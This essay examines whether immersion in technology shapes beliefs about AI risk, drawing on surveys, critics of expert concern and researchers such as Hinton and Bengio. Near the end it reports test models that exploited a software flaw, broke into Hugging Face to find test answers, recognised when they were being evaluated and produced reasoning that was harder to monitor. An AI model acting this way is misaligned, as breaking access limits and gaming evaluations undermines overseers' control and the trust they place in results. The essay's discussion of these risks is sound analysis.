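# Whether technology immersion shapes beliefs about AI risk

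## What the question asks

Technology immersion means heavy involvement with technology. AI risk means any harm that people expect from artificial intelligence, ranging from lost jobs and privacy to human extinction. Writers on advanced AI often suppose that immersion is related to a person's beliefs about the risk, but they disagree about how. The disagreement grew louder in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some critics replied that he was wrong about the technology, while others described the world he lives in.

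The everyday version of that description is that people fear AI because they live among computers. Futurism's *AI Anxiety* recommends that anxious readers "get off the computer and touch grass", advice that makes most sense if the computer is part of the problem. In CBS News's *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), two therapists say that anxious people should monitor how much material about AI they take in. Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, says more bluntly in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) that people who push stories of doom are "often caught in bubbles".

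The claim is at least ten years old. In his 2016 conference talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". He also quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had said that the young men building AI were "more comfortable talking to computers than to human beings". But Ito was explaining their hopes. He thought they expected a general AI to spare everyone the mess of politics and society. If the same upbringing explains both excessive hope and excessive fear, it cannot by itself explain why a given person has the fear rather than the hope.

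The everyday claim combines the question of what causes a belief with the question of whether the belief is right. Hamiel raises both within a few words. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hamiel finds this unsurprising because Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for warning that advanced AI could end humanity. That remark is about what caused the belief. Hamiel then asks how the killing is supposed to happen, which bears on whether the belief is right and can't be answered by facts about Hubinger's career.

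Cegłowski separated the two questions, using "inside view" for judging the arguments on their merits and "outside view" for looking at the people who make them, and he argued against AI risk from both. His talk opens with a case in which the two questions have different answers. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hardly anyone outside nuclear physics could have had that worry, so immersion caused it. The worry was also mistaken, but the physicists learned this by calculating, and nobody could have learned it from where the worry came from. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true.

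The causal question is still worth asking because the public has to decide how much weight to give the views of people like Coxon and Hubinger, and that depends partly on how they formed those views. Answering it requires carefully defining immersion and fear.

### Kinds of immersion

"Living among computers" can mean at least four different things. The simplest is spending hours a day online, on a phone or laptop, whatever is on the screen. A teenager who watches football clips all evening is immersed in this sense.

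AI use means how often someone works or talks with AI systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. They made up 34% of adults, while 21% had not used it at all.

Technical work on AI means building, training or studying the systems. Coxon did this kind of work for three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

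Exposure to arguments about AI risk means long familiarity with the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, whether through books, forums, friends or an employer. Staff at MIRI have this exposure, and so would a retired teacher who has read many books on the subject but never used a chatbot.

People come to these activities by different roads, so a person can easily score high on one and low on another. An engineer may train models all day and avoid both social media and books about extinction. An office worker may use a chatbot hourly because the employer pays for it. The Annenberg figures show some of this. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had nevertheless heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, while 9% of heavy users had come across little or nothing. Of adults aged 65 and over, 34% had not used AI, and yet 69% had heard at least a moderate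 amount. (Hearing about AI is only a rough stand-in for exposure to arguments about its risks, since it takes in advertisements and stock market news as well.)

Other people have had more than one kind of immersion. Hubinger has done technical work at Anthropic and spent time at MIRI before that, so we can't tell from his case alone which of the two matters. Any study that finds "tech-savvy" people more or less worried has the same problem if it doesn't specify what they are savvy about.

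### Kinds of belief

Researchers have also measured at least four different things under the name "fear of AI", and a person's answer on one is a poor guide to their answers on the others.

Worry is an emotion that people can feel without making a forecast, and they can feel hopeful at the same time. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compiles global survey data in which the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%, so at least one person in ten must have given both answers.

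People predict that AI will harm society far more readily than they predict that it will harm them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40.3% of Americans rated generative AI very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. Fears about jobs show the same gap. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. TechSpot reported that only 30% of employed people feared AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

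The last of the four is the probability a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field call this P(doom). Hubinger's figure of over 10%, which Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* also reports, is a P(doom) limited to extinction and to one decade. Pollsters usually ask in words instead of numbers, and the wording matters a good deal. In a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults in September 2026, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. One respondent may use "moderate" to mean 2% and another to mean 40%. A few months earlier, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely.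 Someone who puts the chance at 10% would have to say it was unlikely, even though they might be terrified of it.

Jain's survey also shows that voters can hold such a belief without making AI a priority. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September 2026, shows most clearly how easily these measures are confused. It found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This doesn't show that most Americans share Coxon's fear of machines beyond human control, because people could also be concerned about how humans will use AI. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose AI that humans use to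 do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which act on their own. Another 12% had no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. Even if everyone outside the 52% was among the concerned, about a quarter of all Americans were concerned for human survival yet more worried about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI, and the true share is probably larger.

The 73% therefore measures concern, not average P(doom) or what people think the danger is. A study that finds a link between immersion and "AI risk" may have measured any of these beliefs, and the link can differ for each.

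### How a link can arise

Suppose a survey finds that people with more of some kind of technology immersion are more worried about some kind of harm from AI. This could happen in five ways, and more than one can apply at once.

Immersion may distort people's judgement of AI risk. According to the bubble theory, people hear the same stories from the same friends until the stories seem obvious. Immersion can also make people too calm, if daily use of a helpful chatbot makes its failures easy to forget, or if an employee's wealth depends on the company's shares.

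Immersion may instead give people evidence about AI risk. Coxon wrote that he had heard senior people voice fears in private that they soften for the press. If so, he learned something at work that outsiders could not easily learn. The evidence can also be reassuring, since someone who uses AI every day sees it make mistakes.

Belief may lead to immersion, which creates a selection effect. A student who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may take a job in AI safety, and a survey of AI safety researchers will then find them worried, even though the work did not cause their worry. Hubinger worked at MIRI before Anthropic, so he knew at least some of the arguments before he took his present job.

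Belief may also lead people to avoid technology. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of public attitudes (2025), cites a 2018 UK survey in which 29% of respondents said they would avoid AI because they feared it might take their job. This is also selection, but here the worried people are among the non-users. If fear leads some people to enter the field and others to avoid technology, the two effects can cancel out, and a survey may find no link between immersion and worry even though belief affects behaviour in both groups.

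The remaining possibility is a confounder, a third factor that affects both immersion and belief. Age and employment are both candidates. For example, the Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 included a question on whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Many of the non-users have no job to lose, which helps explain why heavy users seem the most worried.

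| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about own job or hours, all adults | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Not working | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| Worried, as a share of those working | 46% | 38% | 42% |

The last row is the ratio of the other two. Among people with work, the original gap disappears. Non-users are slightly more worried than heavy users, but with only 195 non-users in the sample, the four-point difference means little. The result also depends on which belief is measured. In the same survey, heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, even though they looked more worried about their own jobs.

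### What different studies can show

Most of the evidence comes from cross-sections, surveys that question each person once. A cross-section can establish that technology use and beliefs about AI risk are linked, and researchers can control for the confounders they measured by comparing people of the same age, sex or education. But it cannot show which came first. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, use answers that 4,538 people gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024 to ask whether Americans who use generative AI hold different attitudes to AI from people with similar demographics who do not. They call the question exploratory and non-causal.

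In a panel study, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can see whether a change in AI use comes before or after a change in belief. Comparing each person with themselves also removes the effect of lasting traits such as temperament. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The correlation between people's first and second answers, which would be 1 if they lined up perfectly, was 0.66 for frequency of AI use and 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. Some of the difference between the two sets of answers is noise in how people respond, but some may be real change.

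Panel studies are still easy to overinterpret. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported more dependence on AI over a year, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. These are averages for the whole group, so they don't show that dependence weakened people's attitudes. The averages would look the same if the people who became more dependent were not the people whose attitudes weakened, or if AI had lost its novelty for everyone. A shock such as Coxon's resignation can also change what people read and what they believe in the same week.

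Random assignment deals with both selection and confounding. If chance decides who gets the treatment, the groups differ at the start only by luck, and any later difference in belief too large to be luck comes from the treatment. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used random assignment to study policy risks in general, not AI risk. Some participants used an AI tool that produced personalised what-if accounts of a distant risk, while others got an ordinary vignette or a placebo. The tool made the risks feel closer than the placebo did in both studies. Attitudes hardly moved in the first study but clearly changed in the second. Anyone who had measured only how close the risks felt in the first study would have overestimated the tool's effect.

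Evidence about the effects of technical work and long exposure to arguments will mostly stay observational. Experimenters can assign people to a month with a chatbot or an afternoon of reading, but not to ten years in an AI laboratory or to a circle of friends.

None of these designs can show on its own whether immersion distorts people's judgement or gives them good evidence, because immersion changes their beliefs in either case. Telling the two apart requires checking the beliefs against the world, for instance by comparing the forecasts of immersed and less immersed people with what has happened since.

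## The view that expert concern comes from psychology and milieu

A sceptic can put the public's fear of AI down to ignorance, but needs another explanation for researchers who know the technology well and still think it might kill everyone. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, wrote about such researchers in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), a letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. Ng thinks their scenarios owe more to science fiction than to science, so he looked to their incentives and habits of mind to explain why they believe them.

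The best argument for this view comes from Cegłowski's talk on Idle Words. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, did not exist in 2016, so nobody could test a claim about it. People could reason through a long series of abstract steps without checking any of them by experiment, and very clever people are especially good at this. Cegłowski used himself as an example. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about UFOs and similar subjects while driving home at night, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who recalled believing one crank history after another as a young man, although they contradicted each other. If someone is that easy to persuade, the fact that an argument convinces them is weak evidence that it is true. Their beliefs will depend heavily on which arguments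 they happen to hear, and from whom.

This version of the view doesn't require the worried experts to be stupid or dishonest. It is weaker than it was in 2016, because researchers can now experiment on AI systems that plan and act. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill people. Critics who hold the view disagree about what persuades the experts.

### Attention, money and consistency

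Ng first argues that some people benefit directly from warning about AI risk. He says companies that train large models have pressed governments for rules that would burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly. Some entrepreneurs use the danger to attract investors, suggesting that a product powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. People who warn of catastrophe get attention and can present themselves as the ones who will prevent it. New rules also create customers for businesses that help companies comply, and Ng saw this conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

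Others describe the warnings as plain marketing. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* argues that OpenAI presents its products as frightening to sell them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

But an executive can profit from a warning without believing it, so marketing explains people's statements but not their beliefs. Ng also suggests how a reward could produce a sincere belief. He has seen people begin with mild statements about danger, get some praise, and become more alarmist over time. Commitment and consistency bias, the pull to stay consistent with past statements, then leads them to continue. David Shapiro gives a similar account of the physicist Max Tegmark and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary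 Evidence*, on his daveshap newsletter. He says they mistook growing fame for a sign that they were right, and that by then their income and standing depended on the message.

If this is correct, people should warn more strongly after being rewarded for warning, and those who have warned in public should change their minds more slowly than those who hold the same view privately. Both predictions would be fairly easy to check against dated statements. Ng's only evidence is what he has noticed, and he gives no names or counts.

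Some individual cases don't fit this view well. Sigal Samuel reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025) that Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence and turned against it after studying the problem. Someone driven to stay consistent with his earlier views would not have changed his mind, although Yudkowsky has held his new position for about two decades. If Coxon is right that senior people in AI voice fears in private but soften them for the press, the incentives he saw discouraged alarm.

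Ng gives these explanations limited weight. He ends by saying that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should count most. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open source.

### Words that make software an agent

A mathematician and computer scientist who once considered a career in AI safety came to blame vocabulary for concern about AI risk. The mathematician argued that "self-driving car" suggests something like a cab driver, who has good intentions and copes with surprises. If people called it a "pre-driven car", they would think of rules written in advance by a manufacturer and trust it the way they trust a bridge. Similarly, "the neural network learned to recognise objects" can be reworded as "a fitted model sorts images much as human labellers did". After rewording the arguments for AI risk in this way, the mathematician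 no longer found any of them convincing.

This explanation is attractive because it is based on a habit that technical workers have all day. It also clearly predicts that if two groups of researchers read the same argument, one in ordinary language and the other with the language of agency removed, the second group will be less worried. But the mathematician tried the translation on only one reader, who already had doubts. The translation also risks hiding the problem. Someone who describes a chess program as a procedure that picks high-scoring moves, without mentioning wanting or planning, will still lose to it.

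In 2022, Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he announced that a chatbot had become sentient. Stewartson (2026) argues in *AI could kill all humans!* that OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless embraced the old myth of a hidden being inside the machine and built on it. Stewartson was running an AI games studio at the time and trying to get language models to do anything useful, so he found Lemoine naive. Both men were working closely with language models that year, but only Lemoine saw a mind in them, so daily contact can't have been enough to produce the belief.

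The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) treats people who expect AI to wipe out humanity as making the same kind of mistake as the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that he forgets he is talking to a machine when he talks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. But most extinction scenarios require only a machine that is very good at reaching a goal nobody should have given it, whether or not it is conscious.

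### Intuitions about minds and bodies

In the Los Angeles Times essay *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent traces the fear to an intuition much older than computers, that mind and matter are entirely separate. Deep down, she argues, people hold this intuition even when they know that thought happens in the brain. She starts from the finding that people understand objects and agents by different principles. We are astonished when a ball starts rolling by itself, but not when a person gets up and walks to the fridge.

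A machine that behaves intelligently violates this intuition. Berent says people protect the intuition by crediting the machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own, rather than accepting that matter can think. In her account, the clash itself frightens people, who then confuse being frightened with being under threat and imagine that the machine built to serve them will rebel. She finds the same pattern in *Frankenstein* and in the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and turns on its makers.

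Psychologists have tested the starting point extensively, and according to Berent it holds in all kinds of societies. The tests she refers to concern how people think about minds in general. They don't show that people with stronger intuitions of this kind are more afraid of AI, and they don't cover AI experts specifically. For the theory to explain why only some experts worry, those experts would have to differ from their calmer colleagues in these intuitions. Berent also acknowledges that her account doesn't rule out a robot rebellion. Her separate evidence that AI was weak, such as Siri's inability to find restaurants other than McDonald's, is out of date.

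If Berent is right that the fear comes from human nature, it should be about as common among people who never touch a computer as among people who build them. That would count against the everyday claim about living among computers. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) leaves more room for upbringing, suggesting that a person's position may depend on how deeply they absorbed *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

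### Prophecy and the end of the world

The comparison with religion has the most scholarship behind it, and much of that scholarship is about hope. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, recalls in Hunger for Wholeness' *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci* that he needed a science for his dissertation and chose robotics because he thought robots were cool. He then discovered that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

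Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements that popular books about AI, chiefly those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, share with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts: a feeling of alienation in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and a transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil both regard the body as a burden on the mind. They expect machine intelligence to overtake ours very quickly, at a moment they call the Singularity, after which people will copy their minds into machines and live forever, and the dead may return as simulations. They expect evolution to bring all this about, a role the ancient texts give to God.

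Geraci offers a cultural explanation, in which Christian ideas are so pervasive in American public life that engineers absorb them even after rejecting Christianity. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto holds that manufactured objects can have sacred power, as trees and rivers can. When Japanese factories first brought in industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. If Geraci is right, engineers from different religious backgrounds should tell different stories about AI. The Japanese examples fit this prediction, but Geraci doesn't measure what engineers in either country believe. The examples fit Berent's theory less well, since a fear rooted in human nature should have appeared among Japanese workers too.

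Geraci's label, "apocalyptic", is an awkward fit for fear of extinction. In an extract published by ThePrint from his later book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, he reserves the word for stories in which a better world follows the end of this one, and he calls stories that stop at the end "eschatological". By that standard the best-known recent warning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, is eschatological. But Yudkowsky also sees some hope in superintelligence. He told Samuel that if people could ever align it with human values, it is the only way our species will end up colonising other galaxies. Geraci's *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026) also brings extinction closer to his original theme, since its publisher describes it as a book about futurists who claim that only huge investment in technology can save humanity. Throughout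 his work he studies where the forecasts come from and how they affect public life, and in 2010 he expressly set aside whether they are accurate.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI to the stories of millenarian movements, which expect a catastrophe to bring about a perfect age. These stories commonly move from a corrupt world through prophecy, tribulation and mortal danger to a rescue and finally utopia. Thelot argues that the AI story fits each stage, with the researcher who solves alignment (the problem of making AI pursue human values) as the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

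The sequence fits too many cases to support that conclusion. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, but a real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the sequence as well as an imaginary one. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a good reason to distrust people who announce dates, but it is weak evidence about how often humanity faces extinction, because nobody would be left to keep the list if a prediction of extinction had come true.

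Other writers try to explain what believers gain from their belief in AI risk. Cegłowski calls AI risk a religion that atheists can join, since they don't have to believe in God at the outset and can imagine building one. He counts four ways superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality, and he notes that believers always feel urgency and always need money. The mathematician who distrusted the word "self-driving" admitted to a related temptation. They already had a respected, well-paid and enjoyable skill, so the only thing left to want was cosmic significance, which preventing human extinction offered. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, argues that the fear of death underlies these beliefs. An article from Religion News Service compares AI doomsaying to the comfort some Christians find in the end times, where the power to destroy belongs to someone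 on their side.

A longing for significance or immortality could bias a researcher. The evidence for this would be stronger if researchers with more of that longing were shown to give higher estimates of risk than equally informed colleagues. A fear with an emotional origin can also be about a real danger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, right after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In proportion to population, the war had killed about as many people as earlier great wars, but it shocked a generation that believed in progress. The shock explains why the worry spread when it did, but weapons did become far more powerful, and nuclear weapons existed less than thirty years later.

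### Concern as a worldview

Samuel, who trained in philosophy, found much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* alarmingly persuasive. Then she read people who regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and they persuaded her too. She couldn't hold both views in mind long enough to compare them, a problem she doesn't usually have with arguments. She likens the experience to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next.

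Samuel concluded that the two sides hold different worldviews, which she describes as combinations of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. Because these parts support one another, a worldview can seem more plausible than its weakest part warrants. This would explain how informed people can look at the same systems and disagree so widely. Soares puts the chance of disaster above 95%, while some researchers dismiss it. The headline's accusation covers only the doomers, but Samuel applies the idea to the "normalists" as well, so it gives no reason to discount one side more than the other. She recommends examining the parts of both worldviews separately.

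### The industry's reflection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that technologists fear superintelligence because they imagine it behaving like the companies they know. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and becomes so determined to pick more that it turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang argues that this sounds absurd to most people but not to technologists, because they already know start-ups that hope to grow exponentially, crush their rivals and ignore the damage, and that think about who might stop them rather than whose permission they need. He thinks a superintelligence could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can follow, as the ruthless monopolist Silicon Valley imagines.

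Chiang thinks the fears about AI are probably genuine. He considered the simpler theory, which Lennard has since revived, that the warnings are a deliberate distraction. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had an obvious interest in distracting people from Facebook's use of their data, was not worried about AI.

However, Zuckerberg is also a problem for Chiang's own explanation. The essay's clearest example of reckless start-up culture is Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things". If people feared in machines what they practised themselves, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened. Chiang does not compare AI researchers who have worked in start-ups with those who have spent their careers in universities or government, which would be a proper test.

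The basic plot is also much older than Silicon Valley. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026) traces the story of a magical servant that won't stop working back to Lucian of Samosata, in the second century, then immediately repeats Chiang's diagnosis with approval. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) calls Chiang's mechanism projection, and objects that finding something similar to a predicted machine is no evidence that the prediction is wrong.

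Cegłowski also uses the idea of projection, comparing believers to nine-year-olds in a tent who shine torches and mistake their own shadows for monsters. But he says the influence runs the other way too, because people who expect superintelligence start to copy it by seeking the skills in strategy and social manipulation that they imagine it would need to take over the world. So even if a survey found that ruthless founders were unusually afraid of AI, it would not show whether their character had shaped the fear or the reverse.

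### Distress looking for an object

Michael Smith, who posts as Valentine, gives the most personal diagnosis. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of MIRI's circle and trains people in clear thinking, and left in 2018. In his forum profile, he writes that he later realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In his mid-2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine suggests that some very intelligent people carry pain from infancy, before they had words or a sense of time. Because they can't see the pain as a memory, it colours how they see the whole world. On this account, talking about catastrophe is a kind of crying. Other people in the same condition agree that it is terrifying, which feels a little like comfort but isn't, so everyone has to cry louder. Valentine remembers explaining humanity's neglected problems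 to a stranger at a retreat, probably in 2015. The man said he didn't follow everything but that Valentine seemed upset, and when he offered a hug, Valentine burst into tears.

Valentine thinks the concern about AI is real and much of the logic behind it is sound. He says this makes the distress hard to notice, because anyone who points it out seems to be denying the danger. He also admits that his theory is difficult to falsify.

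Unlike most of these critics, he proposes a date for checking his claim. If distress is driving the community, then in January 2028 its members should still be saying, for new reasons, that doom is close, while the world looks much as it did in 2025. He asks them to reconsider at that point. The first person to reply to the post objected that most people the critic had in mind, even those who expect AI to advance quickly, thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would give them very little evidence. The test also may not apply, because AI has advanced so much since mid-2025 that the world may not look "basically like it does today" by then.

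A more direct test would ask researchers about their early lives and current distress as well as their estimates of AI risk. Even a strong link would need careful interpretation, because distressed people might choose to work on frightening problems, and believing that everyone may soon die is itself distressing.

### Hours at a screen

None of these explanations is that people fear AI because they spend too long at a computer. Joi Ito's remark about young AI builders was similar, but he was explaining their optimism. Epstein also quotes Adam Singer, a marketing executive who used to work at Google. Singer found it amusing that people who "spend entire day[s] on computers" believe we live in a computer simulation, and compared them to ancient people who worked outdoors and worshipped the sun. He was talking about belief in a simulation, though, not belief that AI is dangerous. If his reasoning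 applied to AI risk, it should apply to anyone who programs all day, including people who maintain payroll software.

Critics who blame immersion usually mean immersion in ideas and in the company of certain people. Hamiel writes that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory", by which he means the AI companies, not screens. Cegłowski compares thinking about superintelligence to alchemists' work with mercury, which slowly poisoned them and gave them strange thoughts. The poison in his comparison is the thought experiment, so reading about it in a printed book could have the full effect. The claim about screen time appears mainly as advice to anxious readers, like Futurism's, or as a joke, like Singer's, and serious critics seldom make it explicitly.

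### Critics who also answer the arguments

Many of these writers address the arguments for AI risk as well as diagnosing the people who make them. Cegłowski spends about half his talk on the arguments themselves. For example, he argues that a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also doubts that an AI could make itself cleverer by repeatedly improving the part of itself that does the improving, because minds may be too interconnected to have such a part. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered his points in turn, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) shows that people still share the talk. Hamiel also both diagnoses Coxon and answers his arguments. Chiang addressed the arguments in a later essay than his diagnosis. According to the University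 of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs keep designing better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions.

Thelot, by contrast, summarises the case for catastrophe and compares it with scripture, then draws a conclusion about policy without disputing any step of the case. Whether an explanation of why people hold a belief can by itself support such a conclusion is a separate dispute, which the next critics avoid.

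Several responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* address its argument rather than the psychology of its authors, Yudkowsky and Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by resisting the temptation to reflect on the author or the cultural moment, because a book with that thesis raises only one question that matters. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables where they need evidence, and notes that a third of the book is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. A review in Lawfare finds the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. After Coxon's resignation, Fortune (2026) similarly asked him for emails, screenshots and specific occasions on which AI company leaders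 had seen the technology slipping out of their control and carried on.

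## The view that working closely with AI reveals its risks

When Fortune asked Coxon for emails and screenshots, it acknowledged that someone inside an AI company might have evidence that outsiders lack. Many experts who worry about AI say they have such evidence. They build AI systems or use the most capable ones all day, so they see new abilities and failures months before most people do, and they say this is why they are worried.

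A security breach in 2026 shows how this can happen. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the stronger of them still unreleased, could exploit software flaws. The models found an unknown flaw in network software and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they had concluded that it might hold the answers to the test. Only OpenAI's staff could run the unreleased model, so no outsider could have discovered this behaviour by experiment.

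Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Their careers give this claim some support. Balesni was among the first to notice that AI systems had begun to recognise when someone was evaluating them, and Korbak investigated why the reasoning of some OpenAI models was becoming harder to monitor. A casual user would be unlikely to notice either problem. All three had worked on AI safety for years, so their jobs at OpenAI can't have created their interest in the risks, but could have given them new evidence.

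### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI, and both began to voice worries about it publicly in the spring of 2023.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that Hinton had believed for years that artificial neural networks were inferior to the brain, but in an interview quoted by UNB he said "I have suddenly switched my views". He left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without it reflecting on the company. According to Fortune (2023), he didn't think chatbots were more intelligent than people yet. His reasons for concern were that OpenAI's GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person and could already do simple reasoning, and that he expected it to improve quickly at the current rate of progress.

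He also argued, in remarks quoted by MIT Sloan, that digital intelligences are immortal because when one machine breaks, another can run the same instructions. Neither reason depends on a company secret, since GPT-4 was a rival's product that anyone could pay to use, and the point about hardware holds for any computer program.

Bengio's account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* complicates the idea that working closely with AI reveals its risks. He began his research career in 1986 and for most of it thought he was doing pure science. Later he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that AI systems might act against human intentions. Bengio understood the argument but still believed AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems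 in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and it seemed hard to design safety measures for machines nobody yet knew how to build. He now says he was "looking the other way".

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by its performance and realised that AI had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, although its makers had probably changed little apart from computing power, data and training time. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

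Bengio thinks attachment to his work made this harder to accept. Researchers want to believe they are good people doing something useful, so they push away the thought that they may be contributing to a disaster, or look for reassuring arguments. He told Time it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb.

Bengio uses psychology to explain why some researchers are calm, much as Ng and Cegłowski use it to explain why others are alarmed, and his explanation is no easier to check. If he honestly believed in 2019 that human-level AI might be centuries away, that alone could have kept him calm. Attachment to his work also can't explain why he changed his mind, since he had at least as much to lose in 2023 as in 2019. He attributes the change to the performance of the new systems.

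A public chatbot made Bengio worried about AI, which more than 35 years of technical work and Russell's book had not done. It worried him partly because he knew enough to see how little its makers had needed to change. His immersion in the field helped him interpret evidence that millions of other people could also see.

### What heavy users say others miss

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, makes a similar claim about people who use AI agents all day. His February 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening" received more than 80 million views, according to The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model on 5 February. According to Business Today's *‘If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming’*, Shumer says he could now describe the software he wanted, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished work, whereas a couple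 of months earlier he was still guiding and correcting the AI. As quoted in The Indian Express' *‘This is much bigger than Covid’*, he compares the moment to the weeks before the first Covid lockdowns, when warnings about the virus seemed overblown.

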